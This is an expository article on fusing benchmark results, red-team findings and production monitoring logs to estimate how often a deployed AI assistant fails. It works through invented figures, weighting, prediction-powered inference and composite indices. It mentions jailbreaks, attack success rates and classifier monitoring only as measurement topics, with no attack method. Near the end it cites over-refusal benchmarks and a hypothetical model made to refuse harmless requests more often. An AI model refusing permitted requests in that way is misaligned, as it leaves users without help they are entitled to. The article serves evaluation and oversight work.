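# Combining benchmark, red-team and monitoring data about a deployed AI system: the raw-data, feature and decision levels

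## Three kinds of data and three levels of combination

The developer of a deployed AI system, such as a public chat assistant, usually has three kinds of data about how it behaves. Benchmark scores come from running the system on a fixed set of test tasks, under controlled conditions and with a fixed scoring rule. Red-team findings come from people or programs that try to make the system misbehave. Runtime monitoring logs record what the system received, produced and did in real use, along with any automatic flags. All three are evidence of how often and how badly the system fails, but they can lead to very different estimates.

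Engineers have long combined data from radars, cameras and other sensors. They call this data fusion and classify its methods by the stage at which the data are combined. At the raw-data level, an analyst combines individual records before summarising them. At the feature level, the analyst combines measurements derived from each source, such as failure rates by category. At the decision level, the analyst combines the separate verdicts, alarms or probabilities produced from each source. No published standard appears to apply this scheme to AI evaluation. The fusion literature deals mostly with physical sensors, so applying it to prompts and conversations is an analogy, and it may fail where transcripts differ from sensor readings.

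### What each kind of data records

To judge how strong a record is as evidence, an analyst needs to know who chose the input, what counts as one unit, who judged the output, and which version and configuration of the system ran.

A benchmark's designers choose the inputs, and every system gets the same ones. The unit is one task or prompt. The judge (the person, rule or model that labels an output as a failure or not) is often a rule that compares the output with an answer key, or a second language model that follows a written rubric. The developer knows exactly which version ran, but that version may lack the product's tools, output filter and system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that models often sit inside larger systems and workflows,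 and that benchmarks do not currently measure the cases this produces.

In a red-team exercise, the attackers choose inputs that look likely to work, usually basing each one on the system's last reply, so the inputs are neither fixed nor random. The unit of measurement also varies. A team may count goals (say, getting the assistant to explain a particular crime) or attempts at a goal, and people use "attack success rate" for both. An attacker who reaches a goal once, on the tenth try, has a success rate of 100% by goal and 10% by attempt. The attacker may also be the judge, and so reads the transcript with the goal in mind. The system under attack is often a pre-release version that the developer then patches in response to the findings, which means the findings describe a version that no longer exists.

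In a monitoring log, users choose the inputs for their own reasons. The unit may be a message, a conversation or an action that the system took with a tool. Nobody judges most of the outputs, though a classifier flags some conversations and human reviewers read a small share. The log covers whatever was deployed at the time, so one month of it can include several models, system prompts and filters. It also doesn't record the user's purpose, and a deliberate attack can leave much the same transcript as an accident. Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in the use of its models, who concede that the tool cannot definitively establish what a user intended by a request.

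### What monitoring covers, and what practitioners complain of

Monitoring after deployment is a wider activity than keeping a log. Rao and colleagues wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, which issued their work in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They count as monitoring any kind of measurement of a system that is in at least partial operation, and they sort it into six categories:

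- functionality, whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operational, whether its infrastructure delivers consistent service;
- human factors, whether its outputs are of high quality and the system is transparent to the people who use it;
- security, where it is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance, whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines;
- large-scale impacts, whether properties with wide downstream effects promote human flourishing.

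The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A count of policy violations in flagged conversations could belong under security or compliance, and a developer can learn almost nothing from it about large-scale impacts. A claim that the monitoring data look fine is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the six categories it covers.

The categories draw on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops, held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One attendee complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against." Others found it unclear what to monitor and how. Another said that teams use different logic to generate metrics for each use of a system, and that this prevents anyone from building simple shared tools for monitoring. Rao and colleagues also quote a warning from the literature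 that the lack of standard metrics can make performance measures misleading. The workshop remarks are anonymous and taken from notes, so they show what practitioners find hard but not how common each difficulty is.

For combining sources, the complaint about metrics probably matters most. If two monitoring teams cannot agree on what to count as a failure, there is little reason to expect benchmark developers, attackers and a monitoring team to share a definition. Two further complaints concern the log itself. Distributed systems scatter their records across components, which makes them difficult to collect, and reliable labels for real outputs often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. Rao and colleagues cite an argument for comparing evaluation results from before and after release so that each set can improve the other, but comparing results requires less of the data than combining them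 does.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one assistant, one benchmark run, one red-team exercise with ten attempts at each goal, and one month of real use.

| Source | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 20 failures in 1,000 prompts | 2% of prompts |
| Red team, by goal | 12 of 40 goals reached | 30% of goals |
| Red team, by attempt | 24 successes in 400 attempts | 6% of attempts |
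| Log, classifier flags | 5,000 flags in 1,000,000 conversations | 0.5% of conversations |
| Log, review of flagged conversations | 100 violations in 500 read | 20% of those read |
| Log, review of random unflagged conversations | 1 violation in 2,000 read | 0.05% of those read |

The rates are all calculated correctly, but they range from 0.05% to 30%, a factor of 600, because they have different denominators. Within the red-team exercise, success also varied by goal. All 24 successes came on 12 of the 40 goals, where 20% of the 120 attempts worked. None of the 280 attempts on the other 28 goals did. The overall success rate of 6% is an average across these two groups and doesn't describe the chance that an attack works in either one.

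The 0.5% is not a failure rate either, because four in five of the flagged conversations that the reviewers read were harmless, and the random sample contained a violation that the classifier had missed. A developer would most like to know the prevalence, the share of real conversations that contain a violation. The table doesn't give it, but the two reviews together suggest roughly 0.15% when each reviewed conversation is weighted by the number of real conversations it represents.

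### Where the three levels come from

Esteban, Starr and colleagues, in *A Review of Data Fusion Models and Architectures*, trace the first work on data fusion to mathematical models of the 1960s, followed by applications in robotics and defence in the 1970s. By the 1980s, military researchers working on related tasks were using different definitions of basic terms, including "data fusion". The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a body within the US Department of Defense, set up a group to resolve this. *Data Fusion Group Perspective*, by White, dates the group to 1985, while other accounts give 1986. The group produced a process model and a dictionary.

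*Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991) defines data fusion as a process of associating, correlating and combining data from one or more sources to refine estimates of position and identity and to assess situations and threats. That definition is for people tracking ships and aircraft. Steinberg, Bowman and three co-authors (2024), writing in the magazine of ISIF, the field's learned society, prefer a broader one, "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", in which an "entity" can be anything under discussion, however abstract. An AI assistant could therefore be an entity and its failure rate part of its state, but the definition doesn't show that this analogy works.

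It is safer to call the raw-data, feature and decision levels by name than by number, because the JDL model has numbered levels that mean something different. White's dictionary puts the position and identity of objects at Level 1, the relationships among them at Level 2 and the assessment of threats at Level 3. Later descriptions add a Level 4, which monitors and improves the fusion process. The JDL levels describe the kind of conclusion the analyst wants, while the raw-data, feature and decision levels describe how much each source has been processed before it is combined with the others. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a 2026 preprint, counts at least ten naming conventions in use at the same time and notes that "Level 2" can mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion, depending on the scheme.

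The standard account of the three levels comes from David Hall and James Llinas. Hall and Llinas (1997), in *An introduction to multisensor data fusion*, surveyed a technology that had already spread from target recognition to medical diagnosis and the monitoring of complex machinery. In the opening chapter of a later handbook, Hall and Llinas (2001) described three alternative processing architectures. At the raw-data level, an engineer fuses the sensor data directly, typically with a classical estimation method such as the Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate as each noisy reading comes in. At the feature level, the engineer extracts features from each sensor's data, joins them into one list of numbers and gives that list to a pattern-recognition method such as a neural network. At the decision level, the engineer uses each sensor's data to make a preliminary determination of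 what the object is and where it is, then combines these determinations by voting, by Bayesian inference (updating a probability as evidence arrives) or by a related method.

Also in 1997, Dasarathy proposed a finer classification based on the input and output of each fusion step. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) lists its five types. The right-hand column below is an analogy to AI evaluation and comes from neither author.

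| Input and output | What the step does | A possible counterpart for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data in, data out | Turns raw data into more reliable raw data | Merging two partial logs of the same conversations into complete transcripts |
| Data in, feature out | Extracts characteristics that describe the object | Turning labelled transcripts into a failure rate for each topic |
| Feature in, feature out | Refines features or derives new ones | Correcting those rates for the known errors of the judge |
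| Feature in, decision out | Turns a set of features into a decision | Feeding the corrected rates to a rule that returns "release" or "hold" |
| Decision in, decision out | Turns several decisions into a better or a new one | Merging a benchmark pass, a red-team fail and a monitoring alarm into one verdict |

The pairs are useful because a single project passes through several of them. A team that says it "combined the data at the feature level" has not specified whether it produced another set of rates or a decision to ship. A decision to ship requires thresholds that someone had to choose.

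### Redundant sources, complementary sources and the rule for pooling

Whether combining helps at all depends on how the sources relate. Castanedo takes over a distinction from Durrant-Whyte. Sources are redundant when they provide information about the same target, like two cameras whose fields of view overlap, and combining them raises confidence. They are complementary when they cover different parts of the scene, and combining them gives a fuller picture. (Durrant-Whyte also has cooperative sources, such as sound and video, which together yield information more complex than either.)

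Hall and Llinas give an example of each benefit. Several identical radars following one aircraft estimate its position better than a single radar; with N independent and equally good readings, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √N. The second example pairs a radar, which measures distance well but direction poorly, with an infrared camera, which measures direction well but cannot measure distance. Together they locate the aircraft more closely than either could alone, provided both readings are of the same aircraft.

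If two redundant sources differ by more than chance allows, at least one of them is inaccurate, whereas two complementary sources can differ and both be right. In the invented example, a benchmark failure rate of 2% and a red-team success rate of 30% by goal are compatible, because the first measures responses to ordinary test prompts and the second measures responses to determined attacks. A benchmark and a log are redundant only over the kinds of request that occur in both, so an evaluator has to check how large that overlap is before treating agreement between them as confirmation.

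The classical rule about pooling follows from the same concern. Hall and Llinas allow engineers to combine raw data directly when the data are commensurate, meaning "if the sensors are measuring the same physical phenomena", as two acoustic sensors do. Engineers must combine noncommensurate data as features or as decisions. *An Improved Entropy-Weighted Topsis Method for Decision-Level Fusion Evaluation System* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2022) restates the requirement for manufacturing, where fusion at the data level needs data of the same type.

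When data fail the test for pooling, there is still a choice between the feature level and the decision level. *Feature-level and decision-level fusion of noncoincidently sampled sensors for land mine detection* (2001) deals with noncommensurate sensors that sample different points on the ground. Its abstract calls decision-level fusion the most convenient method for such data but suboptimal in principle, because a mine that some sensors miss does not get the full benefit of the combination. The alternative it describes is to fit a model to the sensor data and use the model's parameters as features.

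Data about an AI system are commensurate when they measure the same quantity on the same unit. Such data still need preparation. White's dictionary defines alignment as processing raw data to a common time base, a common spatial reference and common units. For an AI system, reasonable counterparts would be the same version and period, the same population of requests, and the same unit with the same definition of failure.

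The analogy needs the most care here. An engineer is unlikely to average radar returns and infrared images by accident, because they look different. Benchmark outputs, red-team transcripts and user conversations are all text, so they fit into one spreadsheet with a column headed "failure", and the format doesn't show that a row stands for a prompt in one source, an attempt in another and a whole conversation in the third. In the invented example, adding 20 failures in 1,000 prompts to 24 successes in 400 attempts gives 44 in 1,400, or about 3.1%, which is not the failure rate of any population. The two log reviews are better candidates for pooling, provided the reviewers applied the same definition of a violation to both samples and the analyst allows for the differences in how the samples were obtained.

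### Four approaches and three questions

Esteban and colleagues think no single framework can fit every application of data fusion. A developer with a benchmark, a red-team report and a log has at least four options. The developer can pool the raw records, combine measurements derived from them, or combine separate verdicts. The fourth option is to leave the sources unmerged and weigh them in an assurance case, which is a structured written argument, with evidence attached, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

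These are working approaches, not organised schools of thought, and people often mix them. For example, a team might pool its log reviews, use them to calculate a violation rate for each topic, and then consider those rates alongside the red team's report in a written argument. The choice among the approaches depends on whether the sources measure the same thing and whether results from deliberately chosen tests carry over to real use, where nobody selects the cases. It also depends on how much information is lost when only the sources' verdicts are combined, since errors the sources share can look like agreement.

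## Pooling the raw records

The main argument for pooling prompts, transcripts and conversations in full is that it keeps all the information. Suppose a developer decides, after a benchmark run, that a half-answered request for dangerous information should count as a failure. The analyst can't calculate the new failure rate from the old score of 2%, but can recount the failures in the 1,000 transcripts. The analyst can also apply one definition of failure to all the records, replacing the three different ones that the benchmark judge, the red team and the log reviewers used.

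Individual records also show where sources overlap. If the red team in the invented example attacked the live product, its 400 attempts are also in the month's log, and it triggered some of the 5,000 flags. Analysts could spot this immediately from account names and times, but not from the summary rates of 6% and 0.5%.

Most of the work is making the records comparable. The analyst maps all the records to one schema, removes duplicates, rescores them with one judge, weights each record and calculates an estimate with an interval.

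### One schema for every record

A schema is a fixed list of fields that every record has to fill. For an AI assistant it would need at least these:

| Field | What the analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Separating results from different models, system prompts, tools and filters |
| Input and context | Judging the reply in the light of the earlier turns |
| Output | Scoring the reply again under a new rule |
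| Tool actions | Separating what the system proposed from what it carried out |
| Time | Matching a record to the version then deployed, and to other records of the same event |
| Source | Knowing whether a designer, an attacker or a user chose the input |
| Reason and probability of selection | Calculating how many real cases the record stands for |
| Label and labeller | Comparing judges and measuring their errors |

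A published schema already covers part of this. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for evaluation results and a public repository, which by May 2026 held more than 200,000 aggregated results originally stored in 31 different formats. Each record describes one evaluation run. Pooling at the raw-data level requires an optional companion file, which holds the individual prompts, outputs and scores. Because the format is designed for evaluations, a developer would have to extend it to cover logs of real use, most importantly by adding the reason each record was selected and the probability of its selection.

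Settings that seem minor can change a result a great deal. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an older language model with two published scores on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8. The gap came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that gives a model its questions and scores the answers. Yet averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature (which controls how random the outputs are) and 27% give the platform that served the model. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the rule is to omit it and mark it as absent rather than enter a default.

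Analysts are most tempted to guess missing values when they work with logs. An analyst might infer a log entry's missing model version from the date, and nothing in the finished table would show that the version was a guess. If the developer released the new version gradually, half the users may have been on the old one for another week, and the analyst will attribute to the new version failures that occurred only in the old one.

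*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for recording evidence about the decisions of running AI systems, lists facts that software must not infer. Abak's tool for exporting benchmark results requires a person to declare, in a separate file, whether the evaluator was independent, what access the evaluator had, which safeguards were on and when the run took place. The tool may not reconstruct these facts from filenames or the state of the machine. A measurement declared as not run can never be recorded as a pass.

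The protocol is equally strict about tool actions. It keeps separate records of the decision, the instruction that followed, the execution and the observed effect, because an approved action may never have run. Counting every approved file deletion as a deletion will overstate the harm, while treating a missing execution record as proof that nothing happened may understate it. Abak keeps "missing", "failed" and "indeterminate" as separate results. These distinctions are useful, but he tested the approach on eleven synthetic scenarios of his own, which provide little evidence that real logs can support them.

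Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested common shortcuts for judging whether the records of an AI agent's decision are enough to establish such things as who authorised the action and which policy applied. He built 64 synthetic cases, each a bundle of records about one decision. A rule that accepted any case with a trace attached was wrong in 48 of them (75%). A rule that accepted any valid schema was also wrong in 75%, and one that looked for a ledger was wrong in 50%. The trace and schema rules both accepted all eight cases from which he had removed the context of the decision, including the model and prompt versions. A file can therefore pass a format check while lacking a field that an analyst needs. Stricter checks, such as a dedicated validator for each record format, accepted none of the insufficient cases. Solozobov made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient by design, so the percentages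 don't measure how often real records have such gaps.

### Removing duplicates and scoring again

Before removing duplicates, the analyst has to decide which records describe the same event. If one red-team attempt appears in both the red team's file and the production log, the analyst should keep one copy, and should also exclude the attempt from the traffic total if the aim is to describe ordinary users. If 400 users paste the same jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's restrictions), those are 400 real conversations and all of them count towards prevalence. The analyst should therefore match log records by account, time and conversation identifier, because matching on the text alone would delete most instances of a popular attack.

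Batzner and colleagues leave this decision to the analyst and give every run its own identifier. Their comparison shows why item-level records are useful. They re-ran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared the results item by item with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two sets followed the same recipe but had no examples in common, because a change in row order had led the software to select different items. On another, one model's official outputs were empty and had scored zero, while the re-run produced real answers with low scores. Someone who pooled only the scores would have mistaken this for a small difference in ability.

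Rescoring the records requires the full output, enough context to judge it, and a written rule that makes sense for all three sources. The judge should preferably not know which source a record came from, since a "red team" label can make the judge more suspicious of a transcript. Using the same judge for every record removes differences in definition, but differences between system versions and the judge's own errors remain.

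A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a policy. The posts come from users rather than a model, but the statistical problem is the same. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false positives as true positives. Pinterest estimates its judge's error rates on a random subsample from the same sampling design, because a convenient test set may be easier or harder to label than the platform's real content.

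### Weighting by the chance of selection

Suppose the analyst has done all this for the invented example and the judge has confirmed every label. Adding everything up gives 20 + 24 + 100 + 1 = 145 failures in 1,000 + 400 + 500 + 2,000 = 3,900 records, or 3.7%. Dropping the benchmark and red-team records does not help, since the two log reviews alone give 101 violations in 2,500 conversations, or 4.0%.

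The trouble is that reviewers read one in ten of the flagged conversations but only about one in 500 of the unflagged ones. The remedy is to weight each record by the number of real conversations it stands for, which is 1 divided by its probability of selection. With wᵢ for that weight and yᵢ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise,

prevalence = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

| Records | Failures | Weight of each record | Estimated violations in the month |
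|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flagged conversations | 100 | 5,000 / 500 = 10 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 unflagged conversations | 1 | 995,000 / 2,000 = 497.5 | 497.5 |
| 1,000 benchmark prompts | 20 | none | none |
| 400 red-team attempts | 24 | none | none |

That makes 1,497.5 violations in 1,000,000 conversations. Weighting each group's violation rate by its share of conversations gives 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.0005, or about 0.15%, which matches the earlier figure. The naive figure of 3.7% is about 25 times too high.

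Reading the flagged conversations at a higher rate was still a good idea. A simple random sample of 2,500 conversations would contain about four violations on average, and matching the precision of the two reviews would take a random sample of nearly 6,000.

The estimate is much less certain than it looks, though, because a third of it comes from one unflagged conversation. If the reviewers had not happened to draw that conversation, the estimate would have been 0.10%, and a second violation like it would have raised the estimate to 0.20%. One more violation among the flagged conversations would have added only 0.001 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.009 percentage points for the flagged group's contribution and about 0.050 for the unflagged group's, so the unflagged group accounts for 97% of the variance.

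The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from 0.05% to 0.25%, but that formula is unreliable when it rests on a single event. An exact binomial interval for 1 violation in 2,000 runs from about 0.001% to 0.28%. If the violation rate among flagged conversations stays fixed at 20%, the prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.10% to 0.38%. The lower end is firm because the flagged conversations alone supply 0.10%, and the upper end depends on how many violations the classifier misses.

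*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in a different setting. The evaluators drew samples from a model altered to fail more often, then reweighted them. When those samples covered few of the target model's own failures, the weighted estimates could be far below the directly counted rate, or far above it if a rare failure appeared once and made up most of the estimate.

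A developer should have several people check the label on any record that carries so much weight. Pinterest's system flags estimates that a few heavily weighted positives dominate. Reading ten times as many unflagged conversations would cut that group's standard error from 0.050 to about 0.016 points, but it would take a lot of labor. It takes less to vary the chance of review with the classifier's score, so that a conversation just below the flagging threshold is more likely to be reviewed than an obviously harmless one.

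Dobi and colleagues do this every day. They make an item's chance of selection proportional to its views times a risk score, keep that chance above zero for every item, store it, and divide by it when computing the estimate. The score affects which items get reviewed but never serves as a label. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulation, using the score narrowed the interval by roughly 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than the unmodified score did. This happens because extreme scores leave some items with tiny selection probabilities, and if one of those items is sampled and turns out to be a violation, it gets a huge weight in the estimate.

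### What the benchmark and red-team records are still good for

The benchmark and red-team records get no weight because no real conversation had any chance of becoming one of them, which leaves no selection probability to divide by. To give a benchmark prompt a weight, the developer would need to know what share of real traffic consists of requests of that kind, and would also need grounds for believing that the test prompts fail about as often as the real requests do. For red-team attempts the missing number is how many real users attack with similar skill and persistence, which is harder still to find out. (OpenAI's deployment simulation, which comes up under the question of whether test results carry over to real use, bears on this gap.)

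The benchmark and red-team records remain useful in the pool for other purposes. The 24 successful attacks are known failures, so the developer can run the log's classifier over them. If it flags only 15, the developer learns that the classifier misses some attacks of this kind, but not how many the log contains. An analyst can also use the attack transcripts to search the unflagged conversations for the same technique, then review the matches as a separate group with its own weight. This may turn a lone violation into a group of thirty and narrow the interval considerably. Because the benchmark inputs are fixed, the developer can rerun them after every change to the system and compare the results directly.

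None of this requires treating red-team attempts as a sample from some population. A single successful attempt shows that the failure can happen in the version attacked, and for some harms that may be enough to justify a fix, regardless of how often the failure occurs.

### Correcting many automatic labels with a few human ones

Human labels are the scarce ingredient in all these calculations. An automatic judge can label every record cheaply, but its errors bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The analyst takes the average automatic label over a large set of N records. On a small random set of n records that people have also labelled, the analyst then measures how far the automatic labels are off, and adds that correction:

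estimate = η × (average automatic label over the N records) + (average human label − η × average automatic label, both over the n records)

The factor η controls how much the estimate relies on the automatic labels. At η = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

In an invented example with η = 1, a judge marks 12% of 50,000 replies as wrong. On 1,000 other replies, drawn at random from the same stream, the judge marks 11.5% as wrong and people mark 9%. The judge overstates the error rate by 2.5 points, so the estimate is 12% − 2.5% = 9.5%.

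The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is. Both sets come from the same population, so the average automatic label has the same expected value in each. The two automatic terms therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the expected human label. A poorer judge makes the estimate less precise. If the judge and the people in the example disagree on 45 of the 1,000 replies, the standard error falls from 0.90 points with human labels alone to 0.68, about what 1,760 human labels would give. The best value of η rises with the covariance between the human and automatic labels, and is zero when the two are unrelated. In this example it is around two-thirds, which lowers the standard error to 0.59 points.

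*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate from the same two ingredients by constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the best-fitting values within set limits. Another version of the method divides the inputs into groups, each with its own parameters, which would suit a log with flagged and unflagged conversations.

Prediction-powered inference helps less than it seems to when failures are very rare. In the invented log, the classifier's flags are the automatic labels, and the random human review catches what they miss. With one miss in 2,000 conversations, the correction term depends on that one conversation, just as the weighted estimate does.

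### Monitoring over time

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the estimator to trigger an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Before deployment, they calculate an upper bound on the model's normal error rate. After deployment, they keep updating a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance the developer chooses. The bounds are valid at every step simultaneously, so the developer can check them continually without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

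Their language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on questions from established benchmarks such as MMLU. Each time step added one question labelled by a human and 15 labelled by another model. At step 200 the experimenters began adding harder questions, which a larger model had also got wrong. The true average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at around step 500, and a monitor using only human labels raised one at around step 530.

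So the automatic labels shortened a delay of about 250 steps to about 220, which is a modest gain. Better labelling models did more:

| Labelling model | Average alarm step, η fixed at 1 | Average alarm step, η adjusted to past data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came 170 steps after the crossing. Part of the lag arises because Zhang and colleagues tracked an average since the start of monitoring. That average includes all the good early steps, so the longer a system has run well, the longer new failures take to show. A developer who needs to catch a sudden fault within a day would want to track a different quantity.

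In the experiments, the guarantee by default allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the life of the monitor, and a stricter limit would delay alarms. The method also needs new human labels for randomly drawn records at every step. Labels from user complaints or flagged conversations would not be suitable, because the correction is unbiased only if the labelled and unlabelled records come from the same population. The automatic labels also widen the range of values that the estimate can take at each step, from between 0 and 1 to between −η and 1 + η, which loosens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues show that their monitor is faster only when the reduction in variance outweighs this effect. All the shifts in the experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how long alarms would take on a real assistant's traffic.

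### Privacy, volume and scattered logs

Privacy is the most serious practical objection. Users tell assistants about their health, their employers and their marriages, and pooling the raw records creates another copy of this for analysts to read. The best reply is that the estimate needs only a small part of the text. In the invented example, the analyst needs the full text of 2,500 conversations and, for the other 997,500, only a count of how many the classifier flagged. Pinterest keeps its samples in access-controlled tables with retention limits and does not give its judge the users' identities. Withholding identities is easier with posts on a platform than with private conversations, where the text itself may identify the person.

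Developers can pool cryptographic digests, short fingerprints calculated from the text, instead of the text itself. Digests are enough to detect exact duplicates, but Abak warns that anyone can guess a short or predictable message and check the guess against its digest, and that stable identifiers make it easier to link one person's records across systems. A judge also can't score a digest, so a developer who deletes the text can no longer re-score the records, which was the main reason for pooling them raw. It therefore makes sense to draw the random sample before the deletion date and keep only that sample.

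The volume of raw records is less of a problem than it was. Dobi and colleagues sample from billions of views a day without holding the full list in memory. Each item has a sampling weight w, which determines its chance of selection. For each item, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they enter the sample more often. A language model typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, which costs roughly 95% less than human review.

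Scattered logs, which Rao and colleagues reported as a difficulty, are harder to deal with. Batzner and colleagues supply converters for three widely used evaluation frameworks, but these read evaluation results, so a developer would have to write equivalents for production logs. Sampling first helps here too, because the developer then has to assemble complete records for only a few thousand conversations. Every component needs to record the same conversation identifier when an event occurs, because matching records later by approximate time is again guesswork.

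If some sampled conversations can't be assembled, the analyst should report them as missing and calculate how much they could change the estimate. In the invented example, suppose 40 of the 2,000 unflagged conversations were incomplete. The estimate would stay at 0.15% if all 40 were harmless and rise to 2.1% if all 40 were violations. The true rate is probably close to the lower figure, but long conversations with many tool calls are the most likely to be incomplete, and they may also be the most likely to contain violations.

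## Combining derived measurements

Developers often can't pool the raw records. An outside firm may have kept the red-team transcripts, or privacy rules may bar the benchmark team from the logs. Each team can still calculate rates from its own records and share them, and an analyst can relate those rates through a model even if one is per prompt and another is per conversation. This is the best argument for working at the feature level. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), for example, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but published only aggregate rates and comparisons. Rates also show how far a system missed its target. With a 2% target, a table of verdicts would record failure rates of 2.1% and 9% as the same "fail".

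The features that a developer is likely to have are these:

| Feature | Calculation | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate by harm category | Failures in a category divided by the cases in it | All three, with different denominators |
| Severity | Share of failures above a set grade of harm | Red team, log reviews |
| Refusal rate | Share of requests declined, kept separate for harmful and harmless requests | Benchmark, log |
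| Drift statistic | Distance between this month's mix of requests and an earlier month's | Log |

A simple drift statistic is half the sum of the absolute changes in each category's share. If coding questions grow from 20% to 35% of traffic and every other category's share falls, the drift is 15 percentage points.

To combine such tables, the analyst needs a shared key, which is a column used to match rows, such as system version, harm category or month. Version alone may be too coarse. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more within one deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt over the same period make this hard to interpret. A benchmark run from March and a log from June may therefore reflect different misbehaviour rates even if the version is the same.

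The analyst also needs enough systems that several sources have measured, and most developers have too few. A developer may have only five versions of one assistant, for example. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. Two safety scores appeared to trade off across seven models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The models that were better at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour completed more of the harmful tasks on another test. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative.

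Finally, the features need a common scale, and somebody has to justify it.

### A composite index

A composite index rescales several measurements, weights them and adds them up. Most experience with such indices comes from economics and public policy. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre prepared a standard reference, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), for indices that rank countries on matters such as innovation or industrial competitiveness. An earlier review by Saisana and Tarantola (2002) examined 24 published studies and many methods, including plain aggregation, regression, factor analysis, distance to a target and weights chosen by experts. These methods can rank the same systems differently, as an invented comparison of two assistants shows.

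| | System A | System B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark failures | 2% | 3% | A |
| Attack goals reached | 30% | 20% | B |
| Sum of the percentages | 32 | 23 | B |
| Sum after dividing by baselines of 2% and 40% | 1.00 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 1.50 + 0.50 = 2.00 | A |
| Product of the percentages | 60 | 60 | Neither |

The baselines might be the rates of an earlier version, so that each term expresses a failure rate as a multiple of the old one. That sounds like a neutral way to remove the units, but it sets the weights. Let w be the weight on a point of benchmark failure and v the weight on a point of attack success. System A has the lower index when

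2w + 30v < 3w + 20v, that is, when w > 10v

The plain sum has w = v, so B wins. Dividing by the baselines makes w = 1/2 and v = 1/40, a ratio of 20, so A wins. Now suppose a less skilled red team had tested the earlier version and reached only 15% of its goals. A and B are unchanged, but the same calculation gives A 3.0 and B 2.83, so B is ahead again.

Multiplying the rates removes the need to choose baselines, because dividing the rates by their baselines would change both products by the same factor. Multiplication still implies a weighting, since halving benchmark failures counts exactly as much as halving attack success.

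The ratio of 10 is more useful than any of the index values because the people responsible for the product can debate whether they would accept ten more points of attack success to remove one point of ordinary failure. If one system were better on both measurements, it would rank first under any positive weights, and they would not need to settle this trade-off.

Averages over many benchmarks also contain hidden weights. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 language models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it correlates negatively with ability on the other two (−0.67 to −0.77). Suppose a developer makes a model refuse more of everything,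 and it gains ten points on each of the first two benchmarks and loses ten on the third. The unweighted average rises by 3.3 points, even though users would notice only that the assistant refuses more harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want evaluators to report distinct abilities separately and to justify the weights in any aggregate.

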